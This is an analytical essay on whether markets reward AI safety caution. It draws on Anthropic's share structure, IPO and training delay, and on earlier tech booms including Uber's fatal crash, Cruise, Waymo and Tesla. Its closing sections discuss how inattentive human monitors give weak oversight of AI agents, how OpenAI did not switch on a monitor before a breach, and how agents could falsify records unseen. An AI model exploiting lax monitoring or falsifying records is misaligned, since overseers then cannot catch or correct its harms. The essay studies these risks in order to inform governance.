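At most listed companies, shareholders who dislike a delay can vote out the directors. Anthropic's shareholders can't, because of a structure that the company itself calls novel in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | At most 49.9% in total | Yes |
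| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The company says holders of class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes one exception. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their 50.1% of the votes, those votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's votes. The founders also lose their 50.1% once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

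The Trust is the body most able to force a slowdown, because it can elect and remove most of the board, which can replace the chief executive. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat is vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

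Critics have long doubted the Trust's independence. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an older essay, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The prospectus settles part of this, as Mowshowitz reads it: the founders can still overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, but outside shareholders can't do it alone. The Trust therefore protects the company's mission from outside shareholders better than from the founders.

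As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance profit against its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. This duty allows directors to be cautious but does not require it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and courts defer to directors who made an informed decision with no personal stake in it, so the board could probably defend either a six-week delay or a hurried launch.

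In June, Axios suggested that this duty might make some investors discount the shares. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because there is no otherwise identical company without the duty to compare Anthropic with. Investors do not seem to mind founder control much. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing. This doesn't show that weak voting rights improve returns, because the companies investors most want to own may simply be the ones able to impose them.

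Shareholders still have some influence without votes, because the founders have plenty of reason to care about the share price. Each founder owns about 240 million class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but the remaining 20% would be worth about $4 billion per founder.

Anthropic's suppliers may restrict it more than its shareholders do. It has committed about $750 billion to computing, according to Mills, which is more than eleven years of revenue at July's rate. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. A founder can ignore an angry shareholder, but Anthropic has to keep its revenue growing to meet these commitments.

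### The listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% higher, but closed at $97.17. Reports of how much the company raised range from $81 billion to $119.5 billion because they count different sales. The figures in Anthropic (2026), the company's announcement after the sale closed, make it possible to reconcile them:

| Amount, before fees | What it covers |
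|---|---|
| $81.3 billion | The 980 million shares sold at first |
| $93.5 billion | The same, plus 147 million shares that the banks had an option to buy |
| $91.6 billion | Anthropic's part of the $93.5 billion, leaving out about $2 billion for existing shareholders who sold |
| $26.0 billion | A private sale of class N shares to seven technology companies |
| $119.5 billion | The public and private sales together |

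Anthropic itself therefore received about $117.6 billion. The seven private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which sell chips or computing power. Like the chipmakers in the start-up rounds, they may have been as interested in Anthropic's business as a customer as in the return on their investment.

The reported market values differ for a similar reason. When the shares traded at $87.28 the next day, Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) valued the company at $1.2 trillion counting only existing shares and $1.6 trillion on a "fully diluted" basis, which adds shares the company may still have to issue, for example when employees use their stock options. These values imply about 13.7 billion and 18.3 billion shares. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported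 that the opening price valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. That figure must use the larger share count, since the smaller one gives only about $1.5 trillion.

On 20 November the shares fell 8.5%, to about $89. The wider market decline is an obvious explanation. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that American share indexes had already hit seven-month lows on the day of the listing. *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) lists further worries, including the removal of Nvidia's chief executive, rising interest rates, public hostility to data centres and doubts about whether AI spending would pay off. Anthropic fell less than the best-known AI chipmakers, Nvidia and AMD, which each lost more than 13% on 20 November.

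The fund managers Reuters interviewed talked about the mood of the market and the price, which was roughly 40 times the past year's sales. One said he didn't think investors saw anything "inherently wrong with the company". None mentioned the dangers that take up a third of the prospectus. A few quotations from a bad day can't show what all investors were thinking, but they are consistent with PitchBook's scoring system, which also left out safety.

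### The delay and the proposed law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was not good enough. The company planned to use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

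Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, which delayed some launches. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on improving future ones.

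Amodei also outlined a law for the whole industry with five parts:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of new frontier models, including those they use only internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test and audit the models.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees.
4. A developer would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
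5. The government could block the training or release of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The fourth part targets recursive self-improvement. Suppose an AI system could design a better successor in 30 days, and that successor could do the same. Without a waiting period, a company could go through about twelve generations in a year. A 60-day wait after each one would reduce that to about four, while Anthropic's own 14-day wait would still allow about eight.

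The delay was at least partly a surprise. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for a slowdown in an essay published in September, but Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone. Investors who had read it the same way had not priced in a delay.

### Critics and Anthropic's reply

By then Anthropic had lost much of its support among safety researchers. Several prominent ones broke with it in 2026, and some argued that it had pushed the whole industry towards recursive self-improvement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Shortly before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.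 One of the speakers was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety.

Others object to who is setting the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares while its chief executive was writing the rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reports in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because rules that slow everyone down tend to protect whoever is ahead, though such rules can also be good for everyone else.

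Amodei's reply relies on a strategy he calls the Race to the Top. He says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. Customers and reporters can have a similar effect. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that being in the lead also speeds up the field. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

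This is an argument that a market can reward safety, although the market is for staff rather than shares. It is plausible for practices that job candidates can see, such as publishing safety research, but less convincing for expensive precautions inside the company. Amodei offers his own experience rather than data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

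Competitors' behaviour that week was mixed. The Next Web reports in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026) that OpenAI's leaders proposed their own limits on AI capabilities on the same day as Amodei's essay. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

Amodei also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The best example in the prospectus is Anthropic's refusal to let the American government use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Department of War later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic won in a district court in August, lost before an appeals panel in September and has asked for a rehearing.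 It warns investors that the dispute may drive other customers away. This sacrifice is more convincing than a six-week delay because Anthropic has already lost a large customer.

### Why did the shares rise?

Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei announced the delay. Nolan reports a gain of roughly 7% at the open, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) gives the closing price as $106.45, up 15.9%.

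| Date | Price | Change from previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November, close | about $88.90 | −8.5% |
| 25 November, close | about $82.80 | – |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 | +11.0% |
| 30 November, opening trade | $96.63 | +5.2% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +15.9% |
| 3 December, close | about $121 | – |

Investors may value caution. In *AI 개발 늦추겠다는데 주가는 폭등*, a report for the Korean news site Newsway, 김 (2026) attributes the rise in the share price to the delay and takes it as a sign that investors now judge AI companies on safety and trust as well as performance. That could be sensible, because safety helps Anthropic win cautious customers and avoid costly accidents.

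The size of the gain is a problem for this explanation. The Nasdaq rose 1.45% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). If Anthropic's shares normally move one to two times as much as the index, about 13 to 14 percentage points remain to be explained, or roughly $170 billion of market value. Caution alone could add that much by preventing ruin only if investors believed the announcement had cut the chance of the shares becoming worthless from, say, 25% to 15%, and six weeks of extra safety work can hardly do that.

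Alternatively, investors may have mostly ignored the delay and bought for other reasons. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat widely used encryption. *Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026), a German report published three hours before American trading began, already described the shares as rising and discussed speculation about a cryptic post by one of the company's security engineers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, considers the rumours the most important of several causes.

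Anthropic did publish cryptography results that day, but they were less dramatic than the rumours. The Record's "AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say" (December 2026) describes four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. One described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. The shares still gained another 14% by 3 December, though some of the earlier rise might have disappeared after this news if the rumours had caused most of it. Investors may have been impressed that a model could do such research at all, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) still connected that Thursday's trading with cryptography.

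The shares were also recovering before either piece of news. They had fallen into the $70s the previous week, and on 27 November they rose 11% in a strong market, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). By 3 December they had risen for seven trading days in a row, three of them before the delay, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. The streak ended the next morning, when they reached a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 within minutes of the opening.

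Anthropic's shares will join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, and funds that copy the index will then have to own them. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggests that this could push the price up further. Before the delay, Reuters had reported that such funds might buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year. Other investors who expect these purchases have another reason to buy first, whatever they think of safety.

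The third reading is that investors noticed the delay but thought it would cost Anthropic almost nothing. By a rough calculation, pushing all of the company's future profits back six weeks would reduce its value by about 1.1%, or roughly $14 billion ($1 a share), if investors require a return of 10% a year. Even this is probably too high, because Anthropic can keep selling its current models during the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because research continues in the meantime.

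Amodei disagrees, calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic might lose customers as well as time. But investors could also see the delay as a sign of strength, because a company that feared falling behind would be less likely to stop. They had some reason to think so, since METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI. On this view, the shares might rise after an act of caution because it suggests the company is moving very fast.

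The proposed law makes the reaction even harder to interpret. Amodei announced it in the same essay, so any investors who expected Congress to slow Anthropic's competitors had a reason to buy even if they disliked the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026), written while the market was still open, put the proposal rather than the delay in its headline.

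An event study can't separate these explanations. Anthropic's shares had also traded on only six earlier days, too few to show how they normally move. They had moves of −8.5% and +11.0% in that short time, so a loss of even $5 a share from the delay would have been far too small to see.

The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors reward caution. It is somewhat better evidence that markets don't always punish it, because nothing like a collapse followed. That may reassure a chief executive considering a short delay, but investors have not yet had to react to a delay long enough for a competitor to overtake the company.

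January may provide clearer evidence. If Anthropic extends the delay by several months on a day with no other important news, a large fall in the share price would suggest that investors put speed first, while a steady price would be much stronger evidence of patience than the rise in November. Even then, the price would reflect both the longer delay and the news that the safety work had gone worse than Anthropic hoped.

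## What did investors reward in earlier technology booms?

Anthropic has not traded long enough to show what investors reward in the long run. Earlier booms are over, so they show more clearly what raised share prices, what companies did to earn the increases, and who bore the losses when things went wrong.

### Dot-com names

During the internet boom of the late 1990s, many companies added ".com" to their names. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied 95 that did so between June 1998 and July 1999, and found an average abnormal return of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar whether a company did a lot of internet business or hardly any.

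The gain did not fade after the announcement, and the paper calls it permanent. But all of these companies changed their names before the crash of 2000. Cooper, Khorana and colleagues (2005) found in *Managerial actions in response to a market downturn* that far fewer companies added ".com" after the crash and many removed it. Companies that dropped ".com" earned an abnormal return of about 64% over 60 days, according to Rau's *Name Changes*. Managers chose the kind of name that investors were rewarding at the time, as the catering theory predicts.

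Investors did give some weight to substance. Lee (2001), in *What's in a name.com?*, found that share prices rose significantly more when a company combined its new name with other strategic changes. This is compatible with Cooper and colleagues' result, because they looked at the business a company already had, while Lee looked at what it did alongside the name change.

A fashionable label can also attract new money, an effect more relevant to start-ups that depend on funding rounds. Rau and two colleagues studied mutual funds that changed their names to match an investment style that had recently done well, or to drop one that had done badly. In the following year, these funds received inflows about 30% above normal, although their performance had not improved.

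### Blockchain claims

The same thing happened in late 2017 with blockchain, the shared digital ledger on which Bitcoin runs. Stephanie Cheng and three colleagues searched the notices that American companies file about important events, and found 82 companies with usable data that had mentioned blockchain or cryptocurrency. They called a company "speculative" if its first such notice showed no significant commitment to the technology or track record in it. Of the companies that filed their first such notice after January 2017, 77% were speculative, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Riding the Mania of Blockchain* (2019).

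The speculative companies' shares jumped, then lost most of the gain within 30 days. Companies with real projects saw almost no reaction, possibly because investors already knew about the projects. Other studies found the same pattern. Autore, Clarke and Jiang (2019), in *Blockchain Speculation or Value Creation?*, measured an average rise of nearly 13% when companies first revealed an investment in blockchain, followed by reversals over three months. *I am a blockchain too* found an average abnormal return of about 5% on the day of the announcement across 713 announcements worldwide, with higher returns for speculative ones.

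The best-known case is Long Island Iced Tea, a soft drinks company that renamed itself Long Blockchain in December 2017. The company admitted in its press release that it might never develop any blockchain technology. The shares still rose more than 380% during the day, according to the American markets regulator, the SEC (2021). Zaslowsky (2021), in *SEC delists the iced tea company that added blockchain to its name*, gives the rise as 500% and says it was never very clear what the company intended to do.

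Nasdaq delisted the shares in 2018 because it believed the company had set out to mislead investors. In 2021 the SEC revoked their registration and accused three men of insider trading. One had allegedly bought 35,000 shares within hours of receiving the confidential plans and sold them within two hours of the announcement for a profit of more than $160,000, while the people who bought at the high price lost money.

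These studies are strong evidence that investors will sometimes pay a premium for a company because of a word it uses, but much weaker evidence that the premium makes technology dangerous. The iced tea company's new name, for example, harmed only investors. The danger to other people starts when a company has to remove a human check to earn the premium.

### Uber's self-driving programme

Self-driving cars are a closer precedent, because autonomy was the product. Uber was losing money heavily, and a car without a driver would have removed one of its largest costs. Fortune (2017) reported that its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called driverless cars "existential" to the company. But internal documents from March 2017 showed that human drivers had to take over from Uber's system far more often than from competitors' systems, according to Fortune (2018).

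On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes several earlier decisions that had removed safeguards.

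Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One watched the road, and the other recorded the system's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then gave the cars a simpler tablet and combined the two jobs. The company told investigators that this operational decision let it put more test cars on the road. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people.

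Uber also turned off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The third decision concerned Uber's own software. To prevent the car from braking hard at things that weren't there, engineers had it wait one second after detecting an emergency, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If it was then too late to avoid a crash, the car would slow down gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact. The recorded data show how this worked in Tempe:

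| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other", and each change discards the record of her movement |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle and predicts that she will stay out of the car's path |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency, and the one-second wait begins |
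| 0.2 | The wait ends, an alarm sounds, and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

A rough calculation shows what the wait may have cost. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second, about 22 metres from Herzberg. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, the most Uber's software allowed, its speed at impact would have been

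√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second

or about 18 mph. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because brakes take time to reach full force, but a pedestrian is far more likely to survive an impact at that speed than at 39 mph.

The operator was supposed to make up for all of this, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB calls her inattention a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had a camera pointed at her but rarely checked such recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the previous year.

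The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's "inadequate safety culture" and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan. After the crash, it made some simple fixes, such as changing the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's braking could stay on and putting a second person back in each car.

The investigation does not mention pressure from investors, so we can't conclude from it that they caused these decisions. But the fatal accident and nine months off the road did not stop Uber's self-driving unit from raising a large sum. Toyota invested $500 million in Uber five months after the death. Thirteen months after the death, Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $1 billion in the self-driving unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion, as Toyota (2019) announced. By then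 Uber had restarted its tests at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the investors may reasonably have thought that it had learned from the accident.

Delay and cost did more to change investors' minds. Chapman and Hull (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, report that SoftBank, the venture firm Benchmark and others pressed Uber for months to reconsider a project that cost about $500 million a year. Uber handed the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, in December 2020, and also had to invest $400 million in Aurora. SiliconANGLE's *Uber sells its autonomous vehicle unit to Amazon-backed Aurora in $4B deal* (2020) puts the deal at 45% less than the unit's 2019 valuation.

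Herzberg died, and Uber settled privately with members of her family. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Cruise

General Motors bought Cruise in 2016. Investors valued Cruise at $14.6 billion in 2018, $19 billion in 2019 and $30 billion in January 2021, before it had sold any driverless rides. Cruise told investors that it could earn $50 billion a year by 2030, a target it could reach only by expanding very quickly.

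In August 2023, California allowed Cruise and its competitor Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour, despite city officials' objection that the cars got in the way of fire engines. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state had the company halve its fleet in the city. Cruise kept expanding elsewhere, with cars in Phoenix, Austin and Houston.

On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The car braked but still hit her. It then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise was at fault for the dragging, though arguably not for hitting her.

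The way Cruise reported the accident made things much worse. Its staff played the video to regulators, sometimes over a faulty connection, but did not point out that the car had dragged the woman. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and about a quarter of the staff lost their jobs.

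GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The accident had made both problems worse, but GM might have given up eventually even without the accident.

Not everyone who had backed Cruise lost money. The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million, a small fraction of GM's spending. Microsoft, which had invested at the $30 billion valuation, wrote off about $800 million. But SoftBank's Vision Fund, which had invested $900 million, sold its stake to GM for $2.1 billion in March 2022, a year and a half before the accident. Shareholders who can sell this early make catering tempting.

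### Waymo

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and moved more slowly. Around 2013, Google let employees use an early version of its system on motorways, with instructions to keep watching the road. Cameras showed them putting on make-up, using their phones and falling asleep. The same problem of inattention contributed to Herzberg's death about five years later. After the trial, Google dropped its plan for a product that relied on a human backup and decided to work on a car that needed none.

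For a while, investors and analysts did not reward this caution:

| | Cruise's valuation | Waymo's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $14.6 billion | $175 billion (estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley) |
| 2019 | $19 billion | $105 billion (estimate by Morgan Stanley) |
| 2020–21 | $30 billion | About $30 billion (reported) |
| 2024 | GM ends funding | More than $45 billion |
| February 2026 | – | $126 billion |

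The drop from $105 billion to $30 billion overstates any change of opinion, because the first figure is a Morgan Stanley estimate and the second is the price in a funding round. But Morgan Stanley also cut its own estimate by $70 billion, or 40%, in a single year, partly because it expected human safety drivers to stay in the cars for longer. Its valuation therefore depended in part on how soon the cars could run without a person in them.

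Waymo raised its first outside money, $2.25 billion, in 2020, as Chapman and Hull note. Later that year it opened a fully driverless service to the public near Phoenix, then added cities one at a time. By its own figures, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by autumn 2025, with about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same roads. But in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

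In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, roughly four times its 2020 valuation. About a quarter of the increase is cash that investors had added since then. The rest suggests that markets can reward caution, but the reward came 17 years after the project started and more than five years after the public could first ride in its driverless cars.

Waymo's success isn't purely a reward for caution either. It started earlier than its competitors, employed many of the best engineers and had a very rich parent company. Investors valued it at $126 billion for cars that work without human supervision, which Waymo developed by being careful. Its example is encouraging for a developer whose safety work leads to a more autonomous product, but not for one whose safety work means keeping a person in charge permanently.

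### Tesla

Tesla is a more direct test because it is publicly listed and announced that it was removing its safety monitors. It began selling robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. In December, chief executive Elon Musk confirmed that Tesla was testing cars there with nobody on board, and in January 2026 it began carrying some passengers without a monitor.

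| Trading day | News | Change in Tesla's share price |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2024 | Tesla had unveiled a robotaxi with no steering wheel the previous evening | −8.8% |
| 23 June 2025 | First trading day after paid rides began, with monitors | +8.2% |
| 15 December 2025 | First trading day after Musk confirmed tests with nobody on board | +3.6% |
| 22 January 2026 | Musk announced rides without a monitor | About +4% |

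The American stock market moved by no more than about 1% on any of these days. Tesla was worth about $1.5 trillion in December, so a rise of 3.6% added more than $50 billion to its value. That is more than Waymo was worth in its October 2024 funding round.

This is weak evidence of how much investors valued removing the monitor. Tesla's shares often move by 3% in a day for no clear reason, so neither the December rise nor the January one stands out much from chance. Other news also affected the price, including Musk's promises about humanoid robots on the day of the January announcement. The largest gain followed the launch with monitors on board, and the shares fell sharply after Tesla showed its most autonomous-looking design, the car without a steering wheel. Many investors were disappointed that Tesla had said so little about when and how it would sell the car.

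The four reactions fit better with investors rewarding evidence that a driverless business is getting closer. Removing the monitor and launching with supervision both count as such evidence. This is still a safety concern because a company can produce the evidence before the technology is ready.

Legal penalties have been small by comparison. In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, or about 0.02% of its market value at the time, over a fatal crash involving its older driver-assistance system. Tesla contested the verdict.

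### How far the comparison applies to AI agents

Inattentive human monitors are a problem for AI agents too. In a statement attached to the Tempe report, the NTSB's vice chairman wrote that people are "notoriously poor monitors" of automation that performs well most of the time. Someone who has approved an agent's last 73 requests without finding a mistake will probably not read the next one carefully. A company can therefore advertise human approval and get little protection from it. This weakens the case for approval steps in general and strengthens the case for automatic safeguards like Volvo's brakes.

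Developers are also tempted to turn off safeguards that get in the way. Uber disabled Volvo's braking during tests, and OpenAI had not switched on its monitor for the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. In both cases the harm came during testing, before the company had sold the product.

A car crash is much easier to notice than an agent's failure. Police reached Herzberg within minutes, and investigators could reconstruct the last ten seconds in detail. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach only about a week later, and an agent that falsifies a database may leave no obvious victim. Agents leave logs that can be as detailed as a car's sensor data, but the developer usually holds them. Cruise's handling of its video shows the risk of relying on a company to volunteer the most damaging part of its records.

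Regulators could also stop the cars. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the death, and California suspended Cruise's permits after 22 days. Both acted only after someone had been hurt. Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for tests, and the federal road safety regulator did not test or certify self-driving cars before companies used them, as Lincoln Daily News' *Uber disabled emergency braking* reported. But the threat of suspension still made investors care, because a robotaxi company without a permit has no revenue. American developers of AI agents need no comparable permit. The European Commission's power over market access is the nearest equivalent, but no leading developer has yet lost its business because of it.

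A faulty car can hurt only the people near it, and a robotaxi company has to expand one city at a time, so Waymo had years of evidence from Phoenix before it entered larger cities. But a developer can release an agent worldwide in a day, and thousands of copies can make the same mistake before anyone has studied it.

It is also much easier to show that a self-driving car is safe than to show that an AI agent is. People drive enough miles and crash often enough to give a reliable crash rate, so an investor can check whether Waymo does better. Nobody has a similar figure for how often an accountant or a programmer causes serious harm to outsiders. Without one, it will be harder for a cautious AI developer to prove that its caution has worked, and for investors to pay for it.

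Waymo's approach also required an owner that could wait for returns. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the project from advertising profits for 11 years before Waymo raised outside money. Google could fund AI agents the same way, but Anthropic needs growing sales to meet its computing commitments, and a start-up like Recursive depends on its next funding round.

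## Does investor money change what developers build?

A start-up that needs another funding round has a reason to build what investors like, but that doesn't prove it does. If investors begin to pay more for companies whose agents work unattended, a researcher who wants to build such an agent may get funding that a colleague with a more cautious plan does not. An established developer may drop the approval step from its agent, or it may leave the agent unchanged and just stop mentioning the step in its marketing.

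### Which founders get the money

Venture capital comes in waves. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) studies how these waves affect the kind of company that gets started. It covers more than 12,000 American start-ups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2004, and compares those funded in "hot" periods, when investors were funding many start-ups, with those funded in quiet ones.

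Start-ups funded in hot periods were more likely to go bankrupt. But those that reached the stock market had higher valuations on their first day of trading, held more patents, and had patents that other inventors cited more often. If investors had only lowered their standards in hot periods, the start-ups that survived should have looked worse too. The pattern was strongest among the most experienced venture firms, which also counts against the idea that it came from foolish investors rushing into the market.

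A boom might start because good ideas have arrived, and those ideas could then explain both the money and the patents. To account for this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the money that had recently flowed into buyout funds, which buy mature companies. Pension funds often put more into buyouts and venture capital at the same time, so buyout money helps predict how much venture firms can spend but has little to do with any start-up's invention. The results suggest that the extra money itself moved investment towards more novel companies.

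Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2011), in *Financing Risk and Bubbles of Innovation*, offer an explanation based on financing risk, the chance that a start-up can't raise its next round even though its work is going well. In an invented example with two start-ups, the ambitious one needs $10 million to test an idea with a 10% chance of working. If the idea works, the company needs another $90 million to finish the product and will then be worth $250 million. The ordinary one needs only $10 million and has a 60% chance of being worth $20 million.

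| Expected gain to the first investors | Next round certain | Even odds of a next round |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious start-up | +$6 million | −$2 million |
| Ordinary start-up | +$2 million | +$2 million |

Whether an ambitious idea is a good investment depends on how much money other investors will have next year. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot markets, investors still fund everything they would have funded before, and add "new, more radical things". A boom can therefore make the mix of funded projects riskier without taking money away from cautious ones.

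*Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (Lerner and Nanda, 2020) argues that venture capital suits only a narrow band of technologies. A fund usually has to return its investors' money in about ten years, so it prefers ideas that it can test quickly and cheaply and that can then grow fast. Software fits these criteria well, but new ways of generating energy mostly don't. Lerner and Nanda also worry that a few firms control much of the money, and that venture firms have become less strict about how founders run their companies. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf) reviews research on booms and describes how a surge of money can change which companies get funded, and on what terms, regardless of how good the opportunities are.

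Investors can use a benchmark to learn within days whether the latest version of a self-improving agent is better. They get no such signal from a precaution against a rare disaster, which may work perfectly for ten years without producing any result a fund can show.

The founders who left large laboratories in 2026 to build self-improving AI also fit much of the hot-market pattern. Money was plentiful, the idea was radical, most of the companies had no product, and some of the most experienced venture firms backed them. Their first rounds, though, were far too large to count as cheap experiments. Ricursive started with a smaller seed round but raised far more within two months, which left little time to learn from the first investment.

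The research would also probably have continued without this money. Mirendil's founders, for example, came from Anthropic, where Claude was doing more and more of the research. The funding probably did more to increase the number of organisations trying to automate AI research than to start the work. That increase could still matter, because adding teams usually reduces safety in the racing model.

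None of this research measures danger to other people. A start-up that is likely to go bankrupt is risky for its investors but may be harmless to everyone else. The studies support the claim that a boom funds stranger and more ambitious companies, but whether those companies are more dangerous depends on what they are building.

### Anthropic drops an unconditional pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. From September 2023, it included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels" (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). More capable models required stricter safeguards, regardless of what competitors did.

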